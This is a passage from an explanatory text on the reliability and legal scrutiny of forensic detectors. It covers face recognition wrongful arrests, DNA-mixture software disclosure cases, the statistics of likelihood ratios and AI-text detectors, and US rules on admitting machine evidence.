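The best face recognition software makes very few errors in NIST's tests. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, announced in August that it ranked first in every type of mugshot search, including one against 12 million people. Its errors on photographs from visa and border checks had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

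These results depend heavily on the photographs. The main collection in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) held 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and warns that other settings differ. Every algorithm's miss rate fell after NIST removed some unsuitable images from the mugshot tests for the 2021 edition. These were mostly profile views, faces in tattoos or on T-shirts, and pictures on the wall behind the subject.

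William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in 2020 that one leading algorithm's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1% on good mugshots to 9.3% on pictures taken "in the wild". Software has improved since then, but a miss rate measured on mugshots is still no substitute for a false match rate measured on grainy footage. American forensic guidance quoted by the ACLU recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, with the lower end suitable only in ideal conditions.

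### What happened to Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen with a phone. The ACLU believes the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran its face search on those photographs, in which the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The sergeant allegedly passed on the 93% figure without mentioning the image quality, the number of other candidates or their scores.

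The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. When the investigating officer rang, Dillon denied ever visiting the city and described a scar running from hairline to nose. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county over the three days around the incident. The ACLU alleges that the officer knew all this and left it out of the warrant application.

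Dillon's address alone could have outweighed the match. If half the people in a statewide database live as far from the restaurant as Dillon did, but only one regular customer in 1,000 does, his address has a likelihood ratio of 1/500. In the earlier example, that would cut the probability after a match from 31% to about 0.1%.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of luring a child, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* cites a local report that they did so after seeing text messages suggesting an ordinary day at work. Dillon sued in June 2026.

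The ACLU's account is one side's case, although its 93% figure comes from the officer's notes and the warrant. The sheriff's public comments support part of that account. He said that if anyone offered a face match as grounds for arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. He was not under oath, and his comments don't settle what his sergeant or the investigating officer did.

The statewide system runs IDEMIA's algorithms, according to Biometric Update. Police may have used a different version in 2023 from the one NIST ranked first in 2026, but a better algorithm would not have fixed the problems with the photographs or the omission of Dillon's address from the warrant application.

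### What the Reno officer admitted

The Reno case shows more clearly what went wrong, because the arresting officer has testified. In September 2023, software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger had several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with a photograph. Officer Richard Jager arrested him for trespassing anyway. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* recounts that Jager suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicles department, which allowed Jager to treat a valid licence as further evidence of guilt.

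In sworn pretrial testimony in January 2026, Jager took full responsibility. Killinger's lawyers quote Jager as accepting that the arrest should never have happened and that such a match needed corroboration, which this one lacked. This Is Reno, a local news outlet, reports that Jager also apologised and acknowledged having had no training in face recognition. Jager testified that the force customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses.

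Killinger's lawyers also allege that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests this way. Jager's testimony makes a wider practice plausible but doesn't establish that number. The casino settled, and in March 2026 a judge let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since taken up the case. By October the city's liability depended on how it had trained its officers, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

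Counts of such arrests vary. Biometric Update called Killinger's arrest at least the twelfth in the United States. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio case in April, put the total at 14 or more, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) raised it to 15 in June. Fifteen is probably too low, because police often don't tell defendants that they used a face search. We can't calculate an error rate from it, since nobody knows how many searches led to arrests. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, though Dillon and Killinger are white.

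### Why a line-up doesn't confirm a face match

Before seeking the warrant, police in Jacksonville Beach showed the restaurant manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The officer cited her identification and the face match as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

If a face search picks out an innocent person, that person probably looks like the culprit, so a witness may well pick them out too. The line-up can make this worse, because police choose the other photographs to resemble the suspect, and those people may look less like the culprit than the suspect does.

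Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If police had found the suspect through a tip unrelated to appearance, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time, and the choice would have a likelihood ratio of 12. If a face search had found the suspect, the witness might pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, and the ratio would be 1.2. The first line-up would raise the 31% probability of guilt in the earlier example to 84%, and the second would raise it to 35%.

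According to the ACLU, more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests involved a photo line-up. This doesn't measure how often line-ups go wrong after a face search, because the list leaves out cases in which the witness and the software were both right. Even so, a resemblance that misleads the software can also mislead the witness. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face search followed by a line-up. Phone location data or payment records would be better corroboration, because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

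### How people respond to a machine's answer

Police forces usually rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. David White and colleagues (2015) tested how well this works in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They showed people lists of candidates that software had picked from a large database of passport photographs, and asked them to find the matching face, if there was one. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, but still made errors roughly 30% of the time.

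Telling reviewers the software's answer can also change their judgment. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked several hundred volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers first saw a label stating that a computer or a person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels moved their ratings a full step on the scale towards the earlier decision, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Labels attributed to a computer and to a person had similar effects. So it seems sensible for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see a score.

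The wording of a match statistic also affects how people interpret it. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave 144 students a case in which a suspect's hair matched the culprit's. Of the students told the probability of a match if the suspect were innocent, 22% committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Of those told the percentage of people with such hair, only 4% did, but 21% dismissed the match as irrelevant. The experiment tested students on hair evidence, not jurors on face scores, but "93% match" seems at least as easy to misread.

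### What a report should state

A report on a face search should give the size of the database, the number of candidates, the suspect's rank and score, the other candidates' scores, the software version and the quality of the image. The defence may have to go to court to get any of this, as in *State v. Miles*, a New Jersey case about disclosing the details of face searches. The report should also avoid words like "match" and "identification". In the Ohio case, a detective told a judge only that police had "received an identification", when the software had returned pictures of several people, with a warning on every page to treat them as leads. The trial court excluded the resulting evidence, and the state appealed.

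For a detector with a proper validation study, the expert can report the likelihood ratio and illustrate it with counts. In the essay example, the expert might explain that if 500 of 10,000 essays were machine-written, about 100 of those and 76 of the human-written ones would score between 80 and 94. These counts are easier to follow than a ratio of 25, and they show the assumed base rate.

Scores from 50 to 79 should be reported as "uncertain" because their likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which barely changes the odds. A tester should set this range in advance, using likelihood ratios rather than whichever scores look middling. Staff also need to know that "uncertain" doesn't mean a 50% chance of guilt, since 380 of the 410 essays in that range would be human-written.

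Many European forensic laboratories translate likelihood ratios into words. On a common scale, a ratio from 10 to 100 is "moderate" support, 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong", and 10,000 to a million is "very strong". Jurors have less arithmetic to do with words, but the labels can exaggerate small differences, such as between 90 and 110, and hide large ones, such as between 11,000 and 900,000. The face match in the earlier example would count as very strong support, even though the suspect was probably innocent.

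People also misunderstand the words experts use to describe the strength of evidence. In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence* (2013), Martire, Kemp and colleagues had hundreds of people read about a theft case, varying the strength of the expert evidence. Participants generally adjusted their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires. When the expert offered weak support for guilt, some became less confident that the defendant was guilty, especially if the expert used words instead of numbers. An expert who uses a verbal scale should therefore also give the number and explain that the words describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability of guilt.

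### When detectors disagree

Either the accuser or the accused may doubt one detector and try another, as in Orion Newby's dispute with Adelphi University over conflicting results. A majority vote among detectors would be a poor way to resolve such conflicts, because detectors can differ greatly in accuracy and can make the same errors.

Suppose a second essay detector has the same error rates as the first. If their errors are independent, two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100. But detectors trained on similar examples tend to rely on similar features, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The second column of results below is for a case where, among essays the first detector flags, the second also flags half of the human-written ones and 95% of the machine-written ones. The percentages are the chance that the essay is machine-written, at a base rate of 5%.

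| Result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flag the essay | Ratio 8,100 (99.8%) | Ratio 171 (90%) |
| Only the first flags it | Ratio 9 (32%) | Ratio 9 (32%) |

When two detectors share errors, the second flag barely doubles the strength of the evidence, but a disagreement weakens the case just as much as it would if the errors were independent. An institution therefore overstates its case if it treats agreement as conclusive and dismisses disagreement as a technical glitch.

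Running more detectors also creates more chances to accuse someone. If a lecturer tries five independent detectors on an honest essay, the chance that at least one flags it is 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single detector. If the lecturer then reports only the flag, it looks like evidence with a ratio of 90, but a flag from at least one of five detectors has a ratio of only about 20. The university should choose its detectors before seeing the essay and disclose every result. To rely on two of them together, it needs to run both on the same validation essays and count how often both are wrong on the same essay.

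## Letting the other side examine the detector

A clearly stated likelihood ratio can still be wrong. The accused has the strongest reason to look for the mistake, but the police, the university or the vendor usually holds the information needed to find it. New Jersey courts have spent nearly twenty years deciding how much of that information the defence should get, first for breath-testing machines and later for DNA software and face recognition.

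### What the defence needs

Most of what an accused person needs is ordinary paperwork.

| Information | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The detector's name, version, threshold and settings | Whether the validation study tested the same detector |
| Validation results, with all the counts | Whether the error rates apply to items like this one |
| The exact item scored, the original and any edited copies | Whether someone cropped, sharpened or tampered with it |
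| Every result, including other candidates and other detectors | Whether someone else matched better |
| Logs of who ran the detector, when and how often | Whether staff kept trying until they got a flag |
| A way to run the detector | Whether a trivial change reverses the result |
| Source code, the instructions that programmers wrote | Whether the software does what its makers describe |

Most of the arguments are about the last two rows. Vendors often say a good validation study makes them unnecessary, but a study can miss an error that appears only in unusual cases. Suppose a bug makes the essay detector flag every honest essay containing a certain kind of table, and one honest essay in 10,000 has such a table. A study of 1,200 honest essays has an 89% chance of including none of them. The detector could pass the study even though its false positive rate for those students is 100%. A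 student who could run the detector might find the problem in minutes by deleting the table and scoring the essay again.

Reading the source code is less useful for many AI detectors than for DNA software, where people wrote most of the rules. The behaviour of these detectors depends mainly on millions or billions of numbers learned from examples, and nobody can spot a mistake by reading those numbers. The code can still reveal errors in the surrounding steps, such as how the software divides an essay into windows.

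### What DNA-mixture software computes

When several people have handled a gun, a swab may pick up a mixture of their DNA in tiny amounts. Parts of one person's profile may be missing, and stray DNA may appear. Two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, dominate the analysis of such mixtures in the United States. TrueAllele comes from Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, while forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia developed STRmix. Both programs try huge numbers of possible combinations of profiles and calculate how well each one explains the laboratory's measurements. The result is a likelihood ratio, which compares the explanation that the suspect contributed to the mixture with the explanation that an unknown, unrelated person did.

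In the simplest case, the ratio at one location in the genome is the probability, given the measurements, that the contributor has the suspect's genetic type, divided by the share of the population with that type. If those figures are 60% and 5%, the ratio is 12. The software multiplies the ratios from different locations, so ten ratios of 12 give about 62 billion. If a coding error makes the program skip another location where the evidence favors the suspect, with a ratio of 1/50, the final ratio will be 50 times too high, and nobody could tell from the answer alone.

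The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA analysis program that New York City's medical examiner used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found that the program sometimes dropped DNA locations from the calculation without the user's knowledge. Its published descriptions and validation materials omitted this. The program tended to overstate the evidence of guilt, and the medical examiner stopped using it.

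STRmix had errors too. Two computer scientists told the New Jersey court that one error had affected 60 criminal cases and required new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. A 2021 draft review by NIST concluded that there wasn't enough public data for outsiders to assess how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures.

### Reading the code

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court had the maker of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine, open its source code to independent review. The reviewers found significant errors. The court still accepted the machine as generally reliable, but required changes to the software and set conditions on using its results.

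Corey Pickett's case extended this approach to DNA. In 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Traditional analysis couldn't interpret the DNA on the guns, so prosecutors used TrueAllele. It linked Pickett to a revolver but did not link the other suspect to any sample.

Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote the code, argued that its 170,000 lines were a trade secret and would take about eight and a half years to read. The company offered to let a defence expert view the code under video surveillance and take handwritten notes only, with an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Nathan Adams, the defence's software expert, objected that these terms would stop an expert from running the code or consulting colleagues by email. The company later relaxed some of the terms but kept most.

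The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six. The court found that none of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the intended method. It held that Pickett was entitled to the code and its development records, including bug reports, under a protective order, which limits who may see material and how they may use it.

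A defendant must show a "particularized need" to examine secret material. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how to protect the company's property; and anything else unusual about the case.

Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to order access to TrueAllele's code. In an influential early decision, *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania court reasoned that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. It cited two published studies but did not mention that Perlin had helped write both. Other courts then relied on *Foley* without looking much further, and the New Jersey judges called the resulting line of decisions a "house of cards".

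The argument about testing in *Foley* has some merit, though. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025), a New Jersey trial judge found that tests on samples of known origin had exposed every coding error found in STRmix by then. A California government scientist found three of them by working through the program's calculations by hand. The Pickett court had itself acknowledged that testing first revealed the STRmix errors, although elsewhere it credited code review.

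Caneiro's lawyers got access to STRmix's code under a protective order, and their two reviewers found no bugs. One called the code "quite good". After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge admitted the evidence, but noted that passing a review doesn't prove software is reliable. Neither reviewer had stepped through the code as it ran, and one said he was only forming an overall impression. If a review like that had a 30% chance of catching a serious bug, finding nothing would lower the odds of such a bug by only 30%.

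The New York program is therefore a better example of why experts should read the code, and STRmix of why they should test the software. The two methods also work well together, because an expert who finds an odd rule in the code can build test items that trigger it, while a general validation study might never do so.

### Thirteen items on a face search

A face search depends on people's choices as well as software. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) concerns an armed robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey. State investigators searched for the robber's face using a still from security footage and found no match, but offered to try again with a better image. Local detectives instead sent the footage to New York City police, where a detective captured a new still and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked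 him from photo line-ups, although one had not been there during the robbery.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph and the candidate lists, with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest because New York police held the information and because the software had only supplied a photograph for witnesses to identify. But a resemblance that misleads the software may also mislead the witnesses.

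In June 2023 the appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide everything the defence had asked for. It reasoned that nobody could know whether the information would help Arteaga until they had seen it. A Florida appeals court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Lynch v. State* (2018). Willie Lynch wanted the other photographs that a face search had returned. The court held that he hadn't shown they would help him because he couldn't show that the people in them resembled the culprit, which he couldn't have done without seeing the photographs.

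Arteaga won the argument, but prosecutors said they couldn't provide the details, largely because another state's police had run the search, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024). He had already spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty to go home to his children. His plea is therefore poor evidence that the match was right. The state's public defenders told the news site that prosecutors in other cases also said they had no information about the software. Some vendors make police sign non-disclosure agreements.

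### What *Miles* requires

New Jersey's Supreme Court considered this question in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026). In June 2021, someone shot and killed Ahmad McPherson on a Jersey City street. A confidential informant who hadn't seen the shooting recognised a man in footage from two blocks away as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through a face search and reported "a positive match" for Miles.

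Prosecutors gave the defence four pages of results, apparently from two searches. Five different photographs of Miles took the first five places in one list of ten, but Miles came only eighth in the other. The state police had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear who had run the searches or on what system.

Miles's sister and his former girlfriend recognised him in images recorded about ninety minutes before the shooting. No camera recorded the shooting, and no witness identified him as the gunman. A bystander handed police a note giving the gunman's surname as Collins.

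The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the same thirteen items as in Arteaga's case. They appealed, arguing that the search was only an investigative tool, that they wouldn't use it at trial, and that the informant would have led police to Miles anyway. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, also told the court that face recognition had played only a minimal role. Three civil-liberties and defence groups, EPIC, EFF and NACDL (2025), countered that every search carries its own risk of error. The state's attorney general accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic facts about the search, but not the software's inner workings.

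The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a fixed checklist because what a defendant needs depends on the case. But it ordered prosecutors to identify the tools police used and explain how police used them. The table compares its ruling with the Arteaga list, combining some items.

| Requested in *Arteaga* | Position in *Miles* |
|---|---|
| Software name, maker and version | Disclose |
| Source code | Not on the present record |
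| Facial features measured and their weights | Not specifically addressed |
| Error rates and NIST test results | Disclose performance figures, including public documentation |
| Original and edited search photographs | Disclose |
| Matched photograph, candidates and scores | Already partly supplied |
| Meaning of the score scale | Disclose |
| Database details | Disclose information about the database |
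| Analyst's report and qualifications | Disclose |

The court said this information could matter even if prosecutors never mentioned the search at trial, because it could help Miles challenge the witnesses' identifications, question the quality of the investigation, or point to another suspect. The court relied partly on *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 decision that requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence favourable to the accused, and on New Jersey's unusually broad disclosure rules.

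The ruling lets Miles ask for the source code again once he knows more about the software. The trial judge had ordered its release without first asking whether it was secret and, if so, whether Miles had a particular need for it. Miles's own lawyer told the court, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case."

Disclosing the basic facts first seems sensible. The search in this case was meant to identify the owner of an Instagram account, and two people who knew Miles well recognised him in other images. Even perfect source code wouldn't show whether he fired the gun. The list in which he came eighth and the photographs of the seven people above him seem much more useful than the code.

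The disadvantage is that a defendant may need an expert to explain why the basic information isn't enough. Arteaga had an expert, but many people can't afford one. A checklist would help them because lawyers would know what to ask for and police would know what to keep. The court in effect created a short checklist anyway when it said that such basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

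The court also left open what should happen if prosecutors can't obtain the information, the problem that defeated Arteaga. It seems fair to make the proponent bear that risk by excluding the match and perhaps any identification that depended on it. Otherwise police have little reason to choose software whose results they can explain. New Jersey lawmakers are considering their own rules, but the sponsors said they first wanted to understand how police use the technology (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

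### Does disclosure teach evasion?

In the DNA cases, developers mainly worried about competitors. Cybergenetics warns that releasing source code "can wreck an innovative company". Perlin told Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* that people learn how a car works by driving it, not by reading its blueprints. Neither argument has much to do with evasion, since someone who has already left DNA on a gun can't change it by studying TrueAllele.

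A text-detector vendor has a stronger argument for secrecy, because a student with a private copy of the detector could practise evading it and framing other people. Secrecy may therefore protect honest users as well as the vendor's profits.

Critics reply that security shouldn't depend on hiding how a system works. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This principle doesn't apply neatly to detectors, because most have nothing like a key that can be replaced if stolen, and knowing how a detector works may be enough to evade it. But secrecy can fail even without a court order, since text that evades a public detector often evades a private one too.

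Secrecy can also hide false positives. Suppose disclosure helps cheats enough to cut the essay detector's detection rate from 90% to 50%. If the false positive rate stays at 1%, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 90 to 50. If secrecy keeps the detection rate at 90% but conceals a false positive rate of 5%, the ratio is only 18, while the university still believes it is 90. Secrecy would look better if disclosure cut the detection rate to 10%, because the ratio would then be 10. Whether disclosure is better therefore depends partly on how easily people can exploit what they learn.

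Courts can usually let a defence expert examine a detector without making it public. Showing it to one expert creates much less risk of evasion than posting it online. The risk is smaller still if the vendor has replaced that version by the time of trial, though attacks on an old version may still work on the new one. The vendor needs to keep the old version, or nobody can reproduce the result.

### Access without publication

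A protective order is usually the best compromise in a criminal case. It can bar competitors, keep the software on a secure computer and punish leaks, while allowing the expert to run the detector, save results and consult other specialists. Caneiro's case shows that such a review is practical. But an expert who finds a flaw may not be able to warn the next defendant. The order that Pickett's lawyers proposed, for example, limited use of the material to his own defence.

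Independent testers can produce results that many defendants can use. In *United States v. Lewis*, a federal court appointed a neutral special master to examine STRmix. Lemieux recounts that the special master found persuasive evidence of extremely low error rates, at least when laboratories used the software as two published studies had. But a general test can't show whether an analyst in one case entered the wrong number of contributors or chose a poor photograph, so the defence still needs the records of its own case.

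Research licences could expose problems earlier by letting academics test a product before it is used as evidence against anyone. Cybergenetics already lets people try TrueAllele online without buying it. A licence for a detector should also let researchers attack it and publish unfavourable results, because the public will mostly see favourable ones if the vendor can veto publication.

Withholding only the threshold would harm the accused more than evaders. The accused needs the threshold to know which false positive rate applies. An evader with a copy of the detector can push an essay's score as low as possible without knowing the threshold. Someone who has essays with known scores, but sees only whether each one is flagged, can find a whole-number threshold between 0 and 100 in about seven tries by halving the range each time.

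The case for withholding a watermark's secret key is stronger, because anyone who had it could forge the watermark in an innocent person's writing. An independent laboratory could hold the key and test whatever texts the defence sent.

### Cross-examining a machine

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, normally by cross-examining them in court. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked for the state laboratory, so another expert testified from that analyst's notes. The US Supreme Court held that if an expert's opinion depends on an absent analyst's statements being true, the prosecution is using those statements to prove the facts stated in them. It left Arizona's courts to decide whether the notes were "testimonial", which roughly means made mainly to provide evidence for a prosecution.

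The decision could help a defendant question the people who work with a detector. Suppose a detective picked the accused from a list of candidates and wrote a report, and a second officer relied on that report to vouch for the match at trial. The defence could argue that the first detective must testify. *Smith* is much less help in challenging the software's own score, because American courts have often held that a machine's automatic output isn't a witness's statement.

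A New York appeals court took a different approach to TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2019). It treated the program's report as testimonial but considered Perlin, the program's author, to be the one making the statement, so his availability for cross-examination was enough. This approach works better for software whose author can explain its rules than for an AI detector, whose developers may not know why it gave an essay a score of 96.

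Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that jurors often have to trust a machine's claim much as they would a person's. The claim may be wrong because of the machine's design, the information people gave it or a malfunction. Since lawyers can't usefully question software, Roth suggests other safeguards, including letting the defence test it before trial and see its earlier outputs. For a detector, such access seems more useful than cross-examining an employee who can only report its score.

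The confrontation right offers little protection when police use a detector only to find a suspect. In Miles's case, prosecutors said they wouldn't use the face search at trial, so there might be no statement about it to challenge. The right also doesn't apply to university misconduct hearings or ordinary civil cases. People there must rely on disclosure rules or on whatever access the institution and its vendor agree to provide.

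## Getting a detector's output admitted in court

A defence expert who finds a weakness in a detector can describe it to the jury, but the defence would usually prefer that the jury never hear the output. The judge decides whether to admit it. American judges have faced this question for more than a century, because their first test for scientific evidence came from a case about lie detection.

### From Frye to Rule 702

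James Frye stood trial for murder in Washington, DC, after retracting his confession. William Marston, a psychologist, measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him and concluded that his denial was truthful. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court upheld that decision because physiologists and psychologists did not yet generally accept the test.

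Some states, including New York and Illinois, still exclude novel scientific evidence unless the relevant field generally accepts the method. For an AI detector, admission may depend on whom the judge counts as part of that field. Engineers who build text detectors may accept uses that researchers who specialise in attacking detectors would reject. Acceptance also changes slowly, while a single new language model can make a text detector nearly useless.

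Federal courts dropped the *Frye* test after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability themselves. The Court offered the five Daubert factors (testing, peer review, error rates, standards and general acceptance) as a guide rather than a checklist. For error rates, it cited an earlier ruling that surveyed studies of identifying speakers from visual printouts of their voices.

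In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. A judge could find a similar gap between a detector's test results and an opinion about an item unlike those tested. The Court also held that appeals courts may overturn such decisions only if the trial judge abused their discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same detector, and both decisions can be upheld on appeal.

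*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including an engineer's opinion about why a tyre had burst. A vendor therefore can't avoid scrutiny by calling its detector engineering rather than science. The court also focused on whether the engineer's approach could explain the failure of that particular tyre, more than on whether it was reasonable in general. By the same reasoning, good average results don't show that a detector is reliable for the item in dispute.

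Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now puts these ideas in writing. The proponent must show that the expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule's text has also stated the standard of proof, which is that each requirement is more likely than not met. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight rather than admissibility.

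This standard describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, not how often the method must be right, so being correct 51% of the time doesn't qualify a detector.

### Which attacker sets the error rate?

Attacks make every Daubert factor harder to apply.

| Factor | What a vendor can often show | What attacks leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Results on items of known origin | Whether an attacker who adapted to the detector would have done better |
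| Peer review | Published papers about the method | Whether reviewers considered attacks, or saw the version now in use |
| Known or potential error rate | Both error rates on unaltered items | Whether either rate holds for an altered item |
| Standards | A fixed version, threshold and procedure | Whether someone tampered with the item before the operator received it |
| General acceptance | Wide use and favourable citations | Whether researchers accept the method when someone is trying to beat it |

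The word "potential" in *Daubert*'s "known or potential rate of error" gives judges some room to consider errors nobody has measured yet. But neither *Daubert* nor Rule 702 specifies which attacker to assume, and that choice can reduce a flag's likelihood ratio from 90 to almost nothing.

When someone is accused of evading a detector, the accuser's own account can determine which detection rate applies. Suppose a university is defending an expulsion in court. If it claims that the student submitted unaltered chatbot text, the relevant rate is the 90% measured on unaltered essays. If it claims that the student paraphrased the text first, it shouldn't quote that figure. The relevant rate might then be 50%, which would lower the likelihood ratio from 90 to 50.

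Framing is more difficult because its probability depends on facts that no laboratory can measure. Let t be the probability that someone altered this student's honest essay to trigger the detector, and suppose such alterations always work. The false positive rate for the essay is then

(1 − t) × 1% + t × 100%.

As t rises from 1% to 10%, the rate rises from about 2% to 10.9%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 45 to about 8. So a judge who learns that a hostile classmate had the student's password should want to know who opened the file, however good the validation study was.

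A party may also want to rely on a detector's failure to flag something. Frye and Edward Scheffer, the airman in the 1998 polygraph case, both offered passed deception tests in their own defence. If the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, a pass has a likelihood ratio of (1 − f)/(1 − d) in favour of innocence. For the essay detector, this is 0.99/0.10, or 9.9, but it falls to 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, if evasion cuts the detection rate to 10%. A flag would still have a ratio of 10 in favour of guilt. Judges therefore have particular reason to distrust a pass from someone who had a chance to practise.

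A proponent could reply that attacks affect only the weight of the evidence, since *Daubert* relied on cross-examination and contrary evidence to challenge "shaky but admissible" evidence. That reply seems reasonable if someone has tested the relevant attack and the experts disagree about how much it matters. If nobody has tested an attack that probably occurred, *Joiner* lets a judge exclude the expert's opinion because the gap between it and the data is too large. Under the 2023 wording of Rule 702, the judge has to decide whether the method is reliable in those circumstances before the jury hears the result.

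### An officer who only pressed the button

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so a judge can ask whether face-recognition software is reliable when a specialist relies on its search. The rule may not apply if the officer who uploaded the photograph only reports the result. The Advisory Committee gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

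Other rules don't clearly fill this gap. A party can use a certificate under Rule 902(13) to show that a printout came from a particular computer process, but the score on it can still be wrong. Rule 701 stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need technical knowledge, though an officer might claim to be repeating the software's conclusion rather than offering an opinion. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating out-of-court statements to prove they are true, but it covers statements made by people, not by software.

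Most of the known wrongful arrests after face searches happened at a stage of the case where none of these rules applied. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't govern bail decisions, sentencing or applications for arrest warrants. Better trial rules would not have prevented Robert Dillon's arrest, which followed a warrant, or Jason Killinger's, which followed a casino's alert. Such rules might discourage police from building a case on a match that they couldn't use at trial, but only when police expect a trial and need the match to win it.

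### The progress of Rule 707

In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The rule would require a machine's output offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a person. It would exempt "simple scientific instruments".

The judiciary published the draft rule in August 2025. Nobody had commented by early November, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) eventually received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to proceed for the time being. It had revised the draft enough to require a second round of public comment, and it wanted technologists and lawyers to examine the new version before it decided whether to start that round.

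Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect. Federal rules must pass through several judicial committees, the Supreme Court and Congress, and normally take effect on 1 December. If the judiciary published a new draft in August 2027, for example, the rule probably could not take effect before December 2029. Detectors and language models could go through several generations in that time, which favours a rule that requires current tests over one that names particular technologies or attacks.

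The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed and, if so, how to write it. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) reported that the committee was due to meet in Boston on 15 October. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning about faked recordings. The committee has a separate draft rule for those, Rule 901(c).

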